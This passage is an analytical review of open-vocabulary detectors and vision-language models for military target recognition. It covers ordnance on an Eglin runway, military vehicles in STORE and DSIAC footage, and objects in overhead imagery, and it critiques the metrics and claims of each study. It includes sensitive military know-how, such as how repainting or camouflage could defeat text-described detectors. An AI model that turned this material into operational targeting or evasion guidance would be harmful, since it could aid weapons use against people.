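The 0.75 figure is a weighted precision, although the paper's text calls it a "weighted AP". The paper's table labels it as weighted precision, and the six precisions in the table average to 0.75 when weighted by the number of objects. The table covers only one threshold, which is not enough to calculate an AP.

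The macro average counts every type equally, however many objects it has. The six F1 scores in the table average 0.68, but the published macro F1 is 0.58. Dividing the sum of the six scores by seven gives 0.58, so the calculation probably included an empty seventh class, such as "no detection", with a score of zero. The published figure therefore makes the system's performance look less even across types than it was.

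The precision figures, on the other hand, probably overstate the system's accuracy. The table accounts for exactly 410 objects, all of them real ordnance, so its precision appears to reflect only confusion between types. It would not fall if the system labeled a stain on the runway as a bomb. Palladino and colleagues plot such false alarms separately, per square meter of runway, and say that their densities are too high because some errors were counted twice when the drone made repeated passes. The densities also depend on an area calculated by taking 140 feet as 35 meters, when it is nearly 43.

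### Descriptions that fit the wrong bomb

Everything the system labeled as a 155 mm shell was one, but it labeled only 10 of the 36 shells correctly. Palladino and colleagues blame the shell's lack of distinctive features. There is little to describe apart from its shape and color, and its description also fits other ordnance. The system often mistook shells for PTAB-2.5KOs or Rockeyes, which are also cylinders with a nose piece. It also confused those two types with each other and with the BLU-97, because all three are cylinders with something at the tail.

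This explanation is probably incomplete. If the shell's description were too general, the system should also have labeled other bombs as shells, but a precision of 1.00 means that it never did. If each region takes the label with the highest score, a shell that scores 0.30 on its own description and 0.33 on the Rockeye's would be labeled a Rockeye. Each new type adds another description that could outscore the correct one. Fixing the shell's label might then mean rewriting the Rockeye's description instead of the shell's, which could make the system mislabel Rockeyes it had been getting right.

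Detectors in other settings also find objects they cannot name reliably. In *Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested four detectors on pictures of hats, bags and other belongings on a forest floor. Grounding DINO produced candidate boxes for most of the objects, with an average recall of 78.8 out of 100, but its AP was only 6.5. Fine-tuning raised AP to 51.9 but average recall only to 82.5, so the model had mostly learned to score and name objects it could already locate.

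Another option is to have a stronger model name the objects. In *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models* (2025), Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University and the Army Research Laboratory use a detector to locate objects and a larger VLM to identify them. This approach might help with the shells, but it would require more computing.

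### Bombs that never got a box

The system had a different problem with the BLU-26, a small round bomb that it sometimes missed altogether. Palladino and colleagues suspect that the bomb's color was at times so close to the runway's that the first stage could not find an edge and proposed no box.

Rewording the description cannot help here, just as it cannot help when paint breaks up a truck's outline. A larger VLM cannot help either if it only names what is in the boxes. A pass in different light or with another sensor might make the bomb stand out. Otherwise, someone has to retrain the first stage or replace the model. The BLU-26s happened to match the runway, but an adversary who knew how the system worked could choose colors to cause the same failure.

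### An empty runway with nobody adapting

The trial is good evidence that a general-purpose detector can be useful for recognizing unfamiliar military objects from descriptions alone. Palladino and colleagues say that MM-OVOD had not trained on any of the six types, and most are obscure enough that a general collection of photographs would contain few of them. Getting two thirds of the labels right under those conditions is impressive for a model from 2023.

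The conditions were easy in other ways. The airstrip was flat and otherwise empty, although the Office of Naval Research had asked for systems that work on airfields where craters and debris surround the bombs. Before the test, the organizers also gave entrants data on the targets and sets of labeled images, and stated in the rules that those targets would be on the runway. Draper's team could therefore write its descriptions in advance with good reference material, whereas a soldier who meets an unknown object would have less information.

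The labeled images could also have been used to train a conventional detector and run it on the same 21 layouts, but the paper does not make this comparison. Without it, readers cannot tell how much accuracy Draper gave up by not training. The rules listed the ability to retrain on site as a preference, so the Navy was also open to solving the same problem with fast retraining.

Research on landmines gives a rough idea of how a trained detector might have performed. In *SULAND_v2*, Lekhak, Pulakurthi and colleagues (2026) trained 35 versions of nine detector families to find two types of small mine lying on the ground. On new images from the training setting, the best reached an AP50 of 0.908. On images from another country, with different backgrounds and camera angles, the best reached 0.799, and most of the fast YOLO models stayed below about 0.53. These scores are not directly comparable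 to Draper's F1, because the objects and measures differ, but they suggest that a detector trained for Eglin might have outperformed Draper's recognizer there and then lost much of its lead on another airfield. It is unknown whether Draper's descriptions would have lost less accuracy in such a move.

The bigger gap for judging retraining is that no object changed its appearance during the trial. Palladino and colleagues argue, but did not test, that their users could keep up with such changes by editing a few lines of text, for example if the next generation of landmines were triangular instead of round. Of the 12 descriptions they print, 11 name a color, so an adversary could have made nearly all of them wrong by repainting the objects. A more direct test would have been to repaint half the bombs midweek, then measure how far the scores fell and how long a user took to restore them.

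### Draper's attempt to help users write descriptions

In Draper's *Finding Novel Targets on the Fly*, Palladino says that the system did "reasonably well" and needed "very minimal work" to search for new targets, without the thousands of images a new model would have required. Draper also built a prototype that uses the same approach to warn people and robots on the ground about hazards visible from a drone, and showed it at a military event in 2024.

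The article also concedes that users may not know how best to describe a target. Kim, Karker and colleagues (2025) tested a tool to help them in *An Iterative Feedback Mechanism for Improving Natural Language Class Descriptions*. In the Draper team's example, the driver of a target vehicle has rolled down its tinted windows. The user should be able to tell the system to give less weight to tinted glass, which is quicker than finding pictures of similar vehicles with their windows down.

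The tool works on the description's embedding and leaves the model alone. To remove an unwanted feature, it subtracts part of that feature's embedding,

new description = old description − 0.3 × (average of the unwanted features).

The arithmetic avoids a known weakness of VLMs, which handle words like "without" badly. The tool can also break a description's embedding into related everyday words and let the user switch off any that seem irrelevant.

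Six users tried to improve the description "a jet plane" so that MM-OVOD would find fighter jets among airliners and other aircraft. The test set had 75 images with 41 fighter jets. With the original description, AP was 0.149 on a scale of 0 to 1. The table shows the percentage change from that score to the users' average AP in each of three rounds.

| What the users changed | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
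|---|---|---|---|
| Added distinguishing features | −0.7% | −3.4% | −6.7% |
| Removed irrelevant features | +0.7% | +3.6% | −8.7% |
| Did both | +2.0% | +2.7% | −3.4% |
| Switched off unrelated words | +12.8% | +17.4% | +16.8% |
| Did all of these | +13.4% | +14.8% | +13.4% |

Adding sensible details made the detector worse on average. The score fell when one user added "sharp-pointed nose head", a fair description of a fighter jet, and when another removed "airline company logo", which only airliners have. Switching off words such as "another" and "reminds", which people wouldn't normally use to describe an aircraft, did help. This took users as little as five to ten seconds a round.

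Even in the best result, AP rose only from 0.149 to 0.175, so the detector remained poor at the task. All six users switched off the same words in that experiment, which makes it closer to one result than to six. "A jet plane" is also a vague way to ask for a fighter jet, which left room for improvement.

For users with several targets, the tool compares every pair of descriptions and ranks the pairs by similarity. The experiments did not cover this feature, though it might have been the most helpful one at Eglin. Before the flight, and without any images, it might have shown Draper that the descriptions of the shell, the PTAB-2.5KO and the Rockeye had similar embeddings.

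Replacing the model with a newer one does not guarantee better results. In the same study, YOLO-World, which is newer than MM-OVOD, made no correct detections, and no amount of feedback helped. A newer model such as SAM 3 might do far better than either, but Draper's 2025 study did not repeat the runway trial with one. After the trial, Palladino and colleagues called the software ready to deploy, and they had proposals pending with defense customers. The wider effort to clear airfields has moved more slowly. Johns Hopkins APL (2026), which is working on it with the Army and Navy, reported that prototype development and field experiments were still going on in June 2026.

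### The work that remains without retraining

Draper claims that a new target type needs no retraining, which is true in the narrow sense that the weights stay the same. But somebody still has to keep the system working as targets change, and much of that work would count as maintenance in any other system.

The first step is to write a description of the target. The fighter-jet experiments suggest that knowing the target well is not enough to do this. The description also has to suit the model's embeddings, and users can only find out whether it does by trying it. Draper's third round was often worse than the second, so more effort does not reliably help.

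Somebody also has to set the score threshold. Draper's table uses 0.1, and the paper does not explain the choice, although its plots show more accurate labels at higher thresholds. A new description can raise or lower scores overall, so the old threshold may no longer suit it. Lekhak and colleagues chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on a separate set of labeled images, but a user with a new description and no labeled images has to guess.

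Testing has to cover more than the new target. In the forest study, Kim and colleagues tested how well detectors found people while varying what else the prompt named. One detector, GLIP, scored 48.6 AP on people when the prompt named only people and 58.7 when it also named gloves. OWLv2, which encodes each prompt separately, stayed at 58.0. MM-OVOD, which was not in the study, may behave more like OWLv2 because it proposes boxes before using the text, but the shells at Eglin show that its labels can still compete.

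A test also needs enough objects to be worth running. Finding 10 shells out of 36 is compatible with a true recall anywhere from about 0.16 to 0.44, even if each shell counts as an independent trial. If a rewritten description raised the count to 14, the improvement could be luck. The labels also have to be right. Lekhak and colleagues corrected the labels in an older set of mine images, and the same detections averaged 87.5 AP50 against the corrected labels but scored only 43.0 against the original ones.

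All this is still likely to take less work than a full retraining cycle. It doesn't require a computing cluster, and a user can withdraw a bad description as quickly as they wrote it. The difference is smaller if the description has to be properly tested before anyone relies on it, since testing also requires labeled pictures of the changed target. A team that has labeled 36 shells to check a description already has more examples than few-shot methods typically use, though it would need another set to test the retrained model.

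## Tests on military vehicles the models were not trained on

The bombs in Draper's trial lay on an empty runway, but vehicles stand among trees, drive through rain and often appear so far away that a tank covers only a few dozen pixels. It is also hard to test a model on them fairly, because photographs of tanks are common online and a model that recognizes one may have trained on the same picture.

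### European footage that no public model has seen

STORE, a European Defence Fund project, avoids this problem by filming its own vehicles and sharing the footage only among its partners. In *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026) ran eight families of detector on 3,316 frames from 80 of these videos. The frames show 5,269 vehicles, including T-72 tanks, howitzers and civilian vans, and 5,414 people. Trees or rain partly hide some of them.

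YOLO-World was the only open-vocabulary detector in the test. The others were closed-set detectors, with fixed lists of everyday types such as "car" and "bus", so the researchers merged all vehicles, military and civilian, into one class. A detector that labeled a howitzer as a bus therefore got full credit. The second class was people, and each score covers both classes. The table shows AP50 for YOLO-World and for RT-DETR, the best-performing closed-set detector, before and after fine-tuning on VisDrone, a collection of civilian drone images from Chinese cities and suburbs.

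| Detector | Fine-tuned on VisDrone | All frames | From the air | From the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO-World | No | 27.1 | 15.8 | 28.3 |
| YOLO-World | Yes | 20.6 | 19.2 | 14.6 |
| RT-DETR (large) | No | 29.3 | 18.7 | 29.7 |
| RT-DETR (large) | Yes | 27.3 | 25.8 | 21.9 |

(A score for all frames can be higher than both of its parts, because AP treats people and vehicles separately and the two views may contain different shares of each.)

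YOLO-World did better than the conventional YOLO models, which scored 22.3 to 24.5 without fine-tuning. Its open vocabulary could not have helped, however, because any detector can handle the labels "person" and "vehicle".

Object size affected accuracy more than the choice of model. On AP, which is stricter than AP50, YOLO-World scored 55.2 on large objects and 7.9 on those smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. No model scored above 10 on small objects seen from the air. The test set-up may explain part of the drop on small objects, because every model worked on images of 640 by 640 pixels. A truck 60 pixels long in a frame 1,920 pixels wide shrinks to 20 pixels when the frame is resized to fit. Cutting the frame into tiles might let the models detect some of these vehicles without further training.

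The stricter measure also lowers scores for errors that would hardly matter to a soldier. Liezenga and colleagues' labelers included a tank's barrel in the box, while the models often left it out. If a hull is 7 meters long and the barrel extends another 2.5, a box that fits the hull exactly in a side view has an IoU of 7/9.5, or 0.74. It fails half of the ten IoU thresholds that plain AP averages over.

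Liezenga and colleagues conclude that in-domain training, meaning training on images like those the system will process in use, is "still crucial". But they did not train any model on STORE footage, and left this to future work. The low scores show that these detectors were not good enough without further training, but not how much training would have improved them. Some of the vehicles may be too small or too well hidden for any detector. Training on 60 of the videos and testing on the other 20 would have measured the improvement directly.

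The VisDrone results are indirect evidence for the conclusion. Fine-tuning on VisDrone, a set of civilian drone images, improved every detector's score on aerial images, by 3.4 points for YOLO-World and by 9.6 for a smaller RT-DETR. VisDrone contains no tanks, so the gains must have come from learning about the viewpoint and the small size of the objects. The same training roughly halved YOLO-World's score on ground images. The comparison between air and ground is uncertain, because all the aerial frames come from one site in France and all the ground frames from one in Norway.

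The study also does not report testing prompts such as "tank", example images, or a newer open-vocabulary detector such as SAM 3, all of which would have taken less work than training.

The test also provides little evidence about how the detectors would perform against an adversary who adapts. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) lists camouflage among the conditions that the STORE campaign simulated, but it does not report separate detector scores for camouflaged and plain vehicles.

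### One word for the detector, a larger model for the name

Ranasinghe and colleagues at Johns Hopkins applied their two-stage pipeline, published in January 2025, to military vehicles. YOLO-World, prompted only with "vehicle", draws boxes around vehicles, and a large VLM then names what is in each box.

More specific names had failed as prompts. YOLO-World learned to match words to regions mostly from everyday objects, so the embedding of an unfamiliar military vehicle is not close to the embedding of its name. When the team typed such a name, the detector could still draw a box in the right place, but with a confidence of only a few hundredths or thousandths, which any ordinary threshold would discard. The scores also changed with the keywords, so it was hard to pick a lower threshold that would work throughout.

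Specific prompts also require knowing what is in the picture. The team considered having a VLM suggest names from the whole scene first, but VLMs missed some objects that appeared small in the frame. The detector could locate an unfamiliar object even when the prompt gave a similar or wrong name. Because exact names added little to the search, the team dropped them. The sample pictures suggest that "vehicle" locates objects as well as a longer list does, but the team gives no recall figures.

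A broad prompt may also work better on vehicles with new paint, since a striped truck is still recognizably a vehicle. The VLM then has to make the difficult distinctions. The team prompted it in four ways, having it either name the vehicle freely or choose from a list that included "novel", and either answer at once or describe the vehicle's features first.

The main test used 2,595 images of eight military vehicle types from DSIAC, a public US Army collection. According to *YOLOatr* (2025), the Army filmed each vehicle driving in a circle, by day and by night, to record it from 72 angles. *FDCT* (2025) lists ten types in the full collection, including a pickup and a T-72. The table gives the percentage of correct names for the best-known commercial model in the test and for LLaVA-Next, an open model.

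| Model | Prompt | 1,000 m | 2,000 m | 3,000–5,000 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Free answer | 67.2 | 66.9 | not reported |
| GPT-4o | List | 69.3 | 67.0 | not reported |
| GPT-4o | Description, then free answer | 68.5 | 69.2 | 34.2 |
| GPT-4o | Description, then list | 73.6 | 73.5 | 36.4 |
| LLaVA-Next | Free answer | 57.3 | 56.3 | not reported |
| LLaVA-Next | List | 60.8 | 57.5 | not reported |
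| LLaVA-Next | Description, then free answer | 61.5 | 60.0 | 15.5 |
| LLaVA-Next | Description, then list | 53.8 | 48.8 | 17.2 |

GPT-4o's accuracy barely fell between 1,000 and 2,000 meters, but dropped by about half beyond that. CLIP's accuracy never exceeded 20% and fell below 2% at the longest ranges.

Ranasinghe and colleagues report that describing the vehicle first improved recognition. But in their table, four of the 13 models, including LLaVA-Next, did worse at both of the shorter ranges with a description followed by a list than with the list alone.

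The team also marked the free answers generously. For each vehicle type, it counted the word the model used most often as correct. If a model called 70 out of 100 BMP-2 infantry fighting vehicles "tank", "tank" would become the right answer and the model would score 70%. This measures a model's consistency more than whether it can identify a BMP-2.

The thermal imagery test used civilian road scenes. GPT-4o scored between 58.2% and 63.1%, depending on the prompt, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored highest at 64.9%. The VLMs improved on YOLO-World's own naming less in thermal images than in ordinary ones. In one thermal example, a model first mistook an armored personnel carrier for a tank, then corrected itself after describing it. Descriptions can also mislead, as when GPT-4o called a tank in simulated rain a boat, citing its "curved hull" and the water around it.

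The paper's numbers contain a pattern that independent measurements would be very unlikely to produce. With the free-answer prompt, each of the 13 models scored between 5.97 and 6.05 points higher on synthetic desert scenes than on the thermal road scenes, although their thermal scores ranged from 5% to 58%. Simulated rain then lowered every model's score by between 2.96 and 3.03 points. Nine of the 13 also scored between 2.95 and 3.05 points higher on DSIAC at 1,000 meters than on the desert scenes. The paper does not explain this pattern, which could come from an undisclosed adjustment or a mistake in compiling the tables. Either way, readers have little reason to trust the exact figures, including the loss of accuracy with range, until another team reproduces them. The case for splitting the two jobs does not depend on these figures.

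In *Synthesizing the Kill Chain*, Barkley, George and Barati Farimani (2026) tried the same division of labor with newer models small enough for a laptop. Grounding DINO searched 55 short clips from the video game Battlefield 6 for a "military tank", and a small VLM checked the frame with the most confident detection. In 15 clips, the detector mistook trucks, excavators and similar vehicles for tanks. Two versions of the Chinese model Qwen3-VL rejected all 15 errors, and the smallest model, a version of Google's Gemma 3, rejected 12. However, none of these clips had a tank as its target, so a model that rejected every detection would also have scored 100%.

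Telling infantry fighting vehicles from main battle tanks was harder. The best model got 18 of 20 right and the smallest got 11, close to chance. Barkley and colleagues used only clips in which the detector had found something, so their results leave out any vehicles it missed. No known study has repeated the Johns Hopkins test on real military footage with the large models of 2026.

### Vehicles behind snow, rain and bars

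A VLM needs a reasonably clear view of a vehicle to name it. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) at the Dutch research organization TNO measured how quickly accuracy falls as more of the vehicle is hidden. They collected about 50 public photographs of each of 18 vehicle types, including the T-72 and the German Boxer. They then covered increasing shares of each photograph with gray shapes and had several versions of CLIP choose among the 18 names.

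The original CLIP models classified 31% to 35% of the uncovered photographs correctly without training on the vehicles. The largest version of PE-Core, a newer family from Meta, reached 88.5%. Random guessing would get under 6%.

The shape of the covering mattered as much as its size. A mid-sized PE-Core model with 81.0% accuracy on uncovered images lost 21.6 points when vertical bars covered about 80% of the image, and 60.2 points when thin streaks of simulated rain covered the same share. Bars leave whole strips of the vehicle visible, which may include a wheel or part of a turret, while rain and snow break up every part. A tarp over the rear of a truck is more like the bars, and foliage or netting is more like the snow, but TNO tested only gray shapes.

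van Woerden and colleagues summarize each curve in one number, the normalized area under the curve (NAUC). With 21 levels of covering, from 0% to 100%, it is

NAUC = (1 / A₀) × (1 / 20) × Σ (Aᵢ + Aᵢ₊₁) / 2,

where A₀ is the accuracy on uncovered images, Aᵢ the accuracy at level i, and the sum runs over the 20 steps between levels. A model that lost nothing would score 1.

By this measure, fine-tuning seems to make a model more fragile. The team trained CLIPA, an older member of the CLIP family, on 16 photographs of each type. Training only its last layer lowered its NAUC in snow from 0.54 to 0.36, and training all its weights instead lowered it to 0.445. But NAUC divides by the accuracy on uncovered images, so if two models are equally accurate on covered images, the one that is more accurate on uncovered images gets a lower score. Multiplying NAUC by the accuracy on uncovered images gives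 the average accuracy across all levels of covering, which is a better guide to how useful the model is.

| Model | Training on the 18 types | Accuracy, uncovered | Average in snow | Average behind bars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPA (large) | None | 55.6% | 30.0% | 40.0% |
| CLIPA (large) | Last layer | 84.0% | 30.2% | 57.8% |
| CLIPA (large) | All weights | 93.3% | 41.5% | 69.3% |
| PE-Core (large) | None | 81.0% | 48.9% | 65.7% |
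| PE-Core (largest) | None | 88.5% | 63.2% | 74.1% |

Full fine-tuning on 288 labeled photographs raised CLIPA's accuracy on uncovered images by nearly 38 points, and the fine-tuned model was at least about as accurate as the original at every level of snow. The STORE test did not measure this kind of gain. Training only the last layer is riskier. At 30% snow, it lowered accuracy from 49.1% to 43.1%.

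Replacing CLIPA with a newer model helped almost as much as retraining it. The large PE-Core is about the same size as CLIPA, and without any training on these vehicles it beat the fully fine-tuned CLIPA in snow. It used images of 336 pixels a side instead of 224, which may explain part of the difference. PE-Core was not fine-tuned in this study, so it is unclear how much fine-tuning would further improve a newer model.

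These were also mostly clear photographs with the vehicle in the middle, and some may have been in the models' training data. Alblas and colleagues ran the same large PE-Core model on 289 vehicles cropped from three public videos of the war in Ukraine. The model only had to name broad types such as "military truck", which is easier than telling a T-72 from a T-90. It got 81% and 88% right in two of the videos but only 45% in the third, which had poor picture quality. Even if the adversary does nothing, a bad camera feed can therefore reduce accuracy as much as a fairly heavy covering does.

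### Objects that nobody thought to name

In all these tests, somebody had already decided what to look for. An adversary may bring out equipment nobody has written a prompt for, such as a launcher under a new kind of cover. Liu and colleagues point out in their work on VL-SAM-v3 that an open-vocabulary detector still needs a list of names when it runs, so it can ignore or mislabel an unlisted object just as a closed-set detector can. An operator can add the launcher to the list without retraining the model, but only after somebody has noticed it.

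Usually an analyst or a soldier has to notice that an object is outside the model's list. Research on out-of-vocabulary detection tries to have the model mark such objects as "unknown" instead.

Su, Huang and Chen (2026), in *OOVDet*, tested this on everyday photographs. Their method trains the detector to separate the listed types from artificial unknowns, created partly by generating text embeddings far from those of the listed names. The detector found 56.4% of the unlisted objects in a test with five unlisted types and 27.6% in a test with 40, compared with 45.1% and 16.8% for the model they started from. Its AP for unknown objects was still only about 10 in both tests, and it gave thousands of unlisted objects the name of a listed type.

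A simpler approach is to add a catch-all prompt. In *YOLO-UniOW*, Liu, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the embedding of the word "object" by treating every labeled object in their training images as one class. They then trained a second embedding, "unknown", on the first embedding's detections that did not overlap with known objects. The detector processes about 70 images a second on a data-center graphics card, so a detector with a catch-all prompt can still be fast.

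Detectors box many unknown objects but then leave them out of the results. *NEST* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) traces this loss in a detector that takes no text prompts. In one test, the detector correctly boxed 61% of the unknown objects and labeled them as unknown, but dropped them at the last step because it keeps only 100 boxes per image and patches of background had scored higher. The Johns Hopkins team saw a similar problem with YOLO-World, which drew good boxes around unfamiliar vehicles but gave them confidence scores near zero.

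To address this, Zhang and colleagues rank boxes by how well they seem to fit an object of any kind. The detector learns to do this from the known types alone, and it found 29.8% to 43.5% of unknown objects, depending on the test. A second component assigns each unknown object to a broad category, so a detector never trained on zebras can at least report one as an animal. An analyst would likewise find "unknown vehicle" more useful than "unknown".

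None of this work used military images, and the unknown objects were ordinary things that nobody had tried to hide. A launcher under a good cover may not look like a separate object. Recall also doesn't measure false alarms. Sheds, boulders and burned-out wrecks also count as objects, and a detector that returns 100 boxes per image would produce 6,000 a minute from video sampled once a second.

A catch-all prompt would be more manageable if an operator ran "vehicle" alongside the specific prompts and looked only at the boxes that match no specific prompt. Similarly, the VLM in the Johns Hopkins pipeline can output "novel" instead of a name from the list, but Ranasinghe and colleagues do not report how often it did so correctly.

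Alblas and colleagues studied how testers can find out what kinds of image a model gets wrong. Their method uses a VLM's embeddings to group test images by their surroundings, then has a second VLM describe each group. It sorted dog photographs with artificial rain, blur and bars largely by type of damage, but it sorted images from the Ukrainian footage mostly by which video they came from. The tested model got only 44% right in the worst group, which came almost entirely from the poor-quality video. The second VLM described that group as "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting", without mentioning the picture quality. The method also needs labeled images of vehicles that somebody has already found, so those images would not include a launcher that everyone had missed.

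## Finding eighty object types in overhead images from their names

In the STORE test, the detectors only had to tell people from vehicles, and YOLO-World still did much worse on images taken from the air than on those taken from the ground. Analysts who search satellite and drone images usually want many more types. In January 2026, Tsourveloudis tested five open-vocabulary detectors on LAE-80C, a set of 3,592 aerial and satellite images with 86,558 labeled objects of 80 types. Most of the types are civilian, such as cranes, ferries and tennis courts, but the list includes "warship". The detectors had been trained on ordinary ground-level photographs, and Tsourveloudis did not tune them.

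| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWLv2 | 31.3% | 24.7% | 27.6% |
| LLMDet | 44.1% | 7.3% | 12.5% |
| YOLOE | 36.7% | 2.0% | 3.9% |
| YOLO-World | 42.1% | 1.5% | 2.8% |
| Grounding DINO, given all 80 names | 11.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |

OWLv2 did best by a wide margin, but 69% of its detections were wrong. In an average image, it found 6 of the 24 objects and made 13 false detections. YOLO-World, one of the few models fast enough for a drone, found 1.5% of the objects.

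Some of the detections counted as wrong may have been right. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Locate Anything on Earth*, assembled LAE-80C from existing collections, each with its own list of types. "Building" comes from the xView collection, but the DIOR collection has no such label. Unless somebody added the missing labels, a correct box around a building in a DIOR image counts as a false alarm. Some names are also misleading. "Passenger car" means a railway carriage, since it comes from xView, whose list puts it between "railway vehicle" and "cargo car". Tsourveloudis mentions it alongside "small car" and "pickup truck", as if it were a road vehicle, and a detector could easily make the same mistake.

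Scores depended heavily on the source of the images. LLMDet reached an F1 of 0.53 on the DIOR images, which tend to show a few large objects. Its cumulative F1 fell to 0.12 once the test included FAIR1M, which has crowded scenes and finely divided types of ship and vehicle. Because the cumulative score also counts the easier images, LLMDet's score on FAIR1M alone was probably lower.

### Giving Grounding DINO the right names

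Tsourveloudis used Grounding DINO to find out why the scores were so low. In "global" mode, the model received all 80 names with every image. In "oracle" mode, it received only the names of types in the image, 3.2 on average. A third mode used the same correct names but ran the model once for each name. Tsourveloudis also tried adding synonyms and putting "Aerial view of" before each name.

| Names given to Grounding DINO | Precision | Recall | F1 |
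|---|---|---|---|
| All 80 | 11.1% | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| Types present, together | 69.7% | 3.1% | 5.9% |
| Types present, one at a time | 60.4% | 3.9% | 7.4% |
| Types present, with synonyms | 62.8% | 2.6% | 5.0% |
| Types present, after "Aerial view of" | 92.6% | 2.3% | 4.5% |

F1 rose about 15-fold from the first row to the third, and Tsourveloudis concludes that confusion between names is the main bottleneck. A plausible explanation is that Grounding DINO reads all the names as one long text, so similar names interfere with one another. Pan and colleagues add that the model's text encoder accepts at most 256 tokens (words or pieces of words), and 80 names of up to three words each use up much of that. OWLv2 encodes each name separately, which may partly explain why it did better.

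But the counts don't support the conclusion. Grounding DINO found 218 objects when given all 80 names and 3,409 when given only the right names, one at a time. Removing the competing names recovered 3,191 objects, less than 4% of the total, and the model still missed 83,149, or 96%. The improvement looks large mainly because the starting score was close to zero.

The scoring rules probably account for some of the misses. The test discarded boxes with a confidence below 0.35, and any box that overlapped a more confident one of the same type with an IoU above 0.1. The overlap rule can remove correct detections in a packed harbor or parking lot. But the test was more lenient than usual in counting a box as correct if it covered 70% of the object.

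The fixed threshold also makes the wording results hard to interpret. Adding "aerial view of" cut false alarms from 2,233 to 160 and correct detections from 3,409 to 2,014. Tsourveloudis treats this as a failure, and F1 did fall. However, the phrase may have lowered all the confidence scores, and a lower threshold might then have recovered many of the lost objects while keeping precision reasonably high. AP would have shown whether it did. The case for the synonyms is weaker, since they lowered both precision and recall.

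Oracle mode also uses only the names of types present in the image, which an operator may not know in advance. It therefore never counts false alarms for missile launchers on images without one. The global test is harsher than much military work in one respect, because someone looking for launchers would type a few names, not 80. A fairer test would have run all 80 names on every image, one at a time, which would have removed the competition between names without revealing which types were present.

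### Names learned from the ground

Tsourveloudis also blames the overhead view. The detectors learned to recognize cars partly by their wheels and buildings by their facades. Neither is visible from directly above, and changing the prompt cannot supply the missing features.

A test of SAM 3 helps separate the two explanations because the model takes one name at a time, so names cannot compete within a prompt. *Promptable Concept Segmentation from Above* reports that SAM 3 scored 11.67 AP from names alone on DIOR's 11,738 test images, still higher than OWLv2, Grounding DINO, YOLO-World and YOLOE under the same protocol. AP rose to 67.35 when SAM 3 was instead given a box around one real object of each type in the image as an exemplar.

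The boxed object counts toward the score, so part of the gain comes from an answer the model was given. Even so, SAM 3 could evidently recognize overhead objects well enough to match one to another. It mostly lacked the connection between an object's name and its appearance from above. Adding the name to the exemplar lowered AP slightly, to 65.90, when the testers scored only the types present. Baseball fields lost 15.2 points, while harbors gained 5.6.

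The testers also measured how much the names of absent types lowered the score. With names and exemplars together, ignoring those types added only 0.82 points. This is further evidence that name confusion isn't the main cause, but it isn't strong evidence because the exemplars had already made the present types easy to find.

Some names work better than others in overhead images. In a separate test with 30 kinds of scene, the part of SAM 3 that predicts whether something is present correctly labeled all 390 images of parking lots and none of the 240 images of churches. The testers suggest that SAM 3 recognizes churches by their steeples and facades, whereas satellite images show a rectangular roof. They did not examine the model's embeddings to check this.

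A model likewise learns what "tank" means mostly from photographs taken at ground level. But satellites photograph every tank from above, however the adversary paints it, so developers can train the model for that view once and keep the benefit.

### One training run on a million objects

Pan and colleagues attempted this with LAE-1M, a training set of about a million labeled objects in overhead images. They merged eight hand-labeled collections and added machine-made labels to widen the vocabulary. For these labels, an earlier version of SAM outlined objects, a VLM named them, and simple rules removed unusable answers. The set has about 1,600 names, too many for the text encoder, so each training step uses 60, made up of the names in the current images and a random selection of others. The random names also train the detector to reject names that don't apply.

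They used this data to train LAE-DINO, a modified Grounding DINO, and reported that this took about 48 GPU-hours. Three detectors from 2026 build on the same data. *DisDop* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) learns to imitate two larger models, including RemoteCLIP, a version of CLIP for overhead images. It also mixes features of the whole scene into those of each object, because a car a few pixels long is easier to recognize on a road. RS-MPOD (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Open Vocabulary*) accepts exemplars as well as text. OTA-Det (Wei, Yuan and colleagues, 2026, *Open-Text Aerial Detection*) can also learn from longer descriptions. The table gives their AP on LAE-80C.

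| Detector | Trained on LAE-1M | AP |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO | No | 0.1 |
| Grounding DINO | Yes | 17.7 |
| LAE-DINO | Yes | 20.2 |
| DisDop | Yes | 22.5 |
| RS-MPOD, text only | Yes | 23.1 |
| RS-MPOD, text and 32 exemplars per type | Yes | 24.1 |
| OTA-Det (medium) | Yes | 31.2 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained Grounding DINO came from the data. The later designs added up to 13.5 points more.

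A large training run like this can replace some smaller ones. Without further tuning, LAE-DINO scored 85.5 AP50 on DIOR, while eight conventional detectors that other teams had fine-tuned specifically for DIOR scored between 66.9 and 81.1. LAE-DINO had already learned DIOR's object types, because LAE-1M includes a sample of DIOR's labels, but it had learned many others in the same run. Fine-tuning it on a quarter of DIOR's training images left the score almost unchanged, at 85.6, but using all of them raised it to 92.2, so a full dedicated set was still worth having.

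The computing was modest, but it relied on boxes that people had drawn over many years for the eight collections. An armed force would need similar labelling for its own sensors and targets.

Wei and colleagues also found a weakness that matters for repainted vehicles. They tested whether a detector that finds "a green taxi on the left" has connected the object with "green". A version trained only on whole descriptions boxed the right object 54.7% of the time, but it also matched the separate attributes at a moderate threshold in only 14.4% of cases. Training on each attribute, along with the other parts of the method, raised the second figure to 44.2% with almost no change in how often the detector found the object. A detector can therefore find the right truck from a description that mentions stripes without having learned much about stripes, and it might fail on a different striped vehicle.

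### Types left out of training

The LAE-80C scores do not measure how well these detectors find new types of object. The detectors were trained on LAE-1M, which draws on the same collections as the test, so their training included labeled examples of the types they were tested on. Yang and colleagues therefore classify LAE-80C as an in-domain benchmark.

In *SOAR*, Liu, Huang and colleagues ran a stricter test by withholding the labels for four of DIOR's 20 types: airports, basketball courts, running tracks and windmills. They ran a similar test on DOTA, another collection of overhead images. The table gives AP50 for their SOAR detector, the earlier CastDet, and two general-purpose designs that were also trained on the labeled types.

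| Detector | DIOR, trained types | DIOR, held-out types | DOTA, trained types | DOTA, held-out types |
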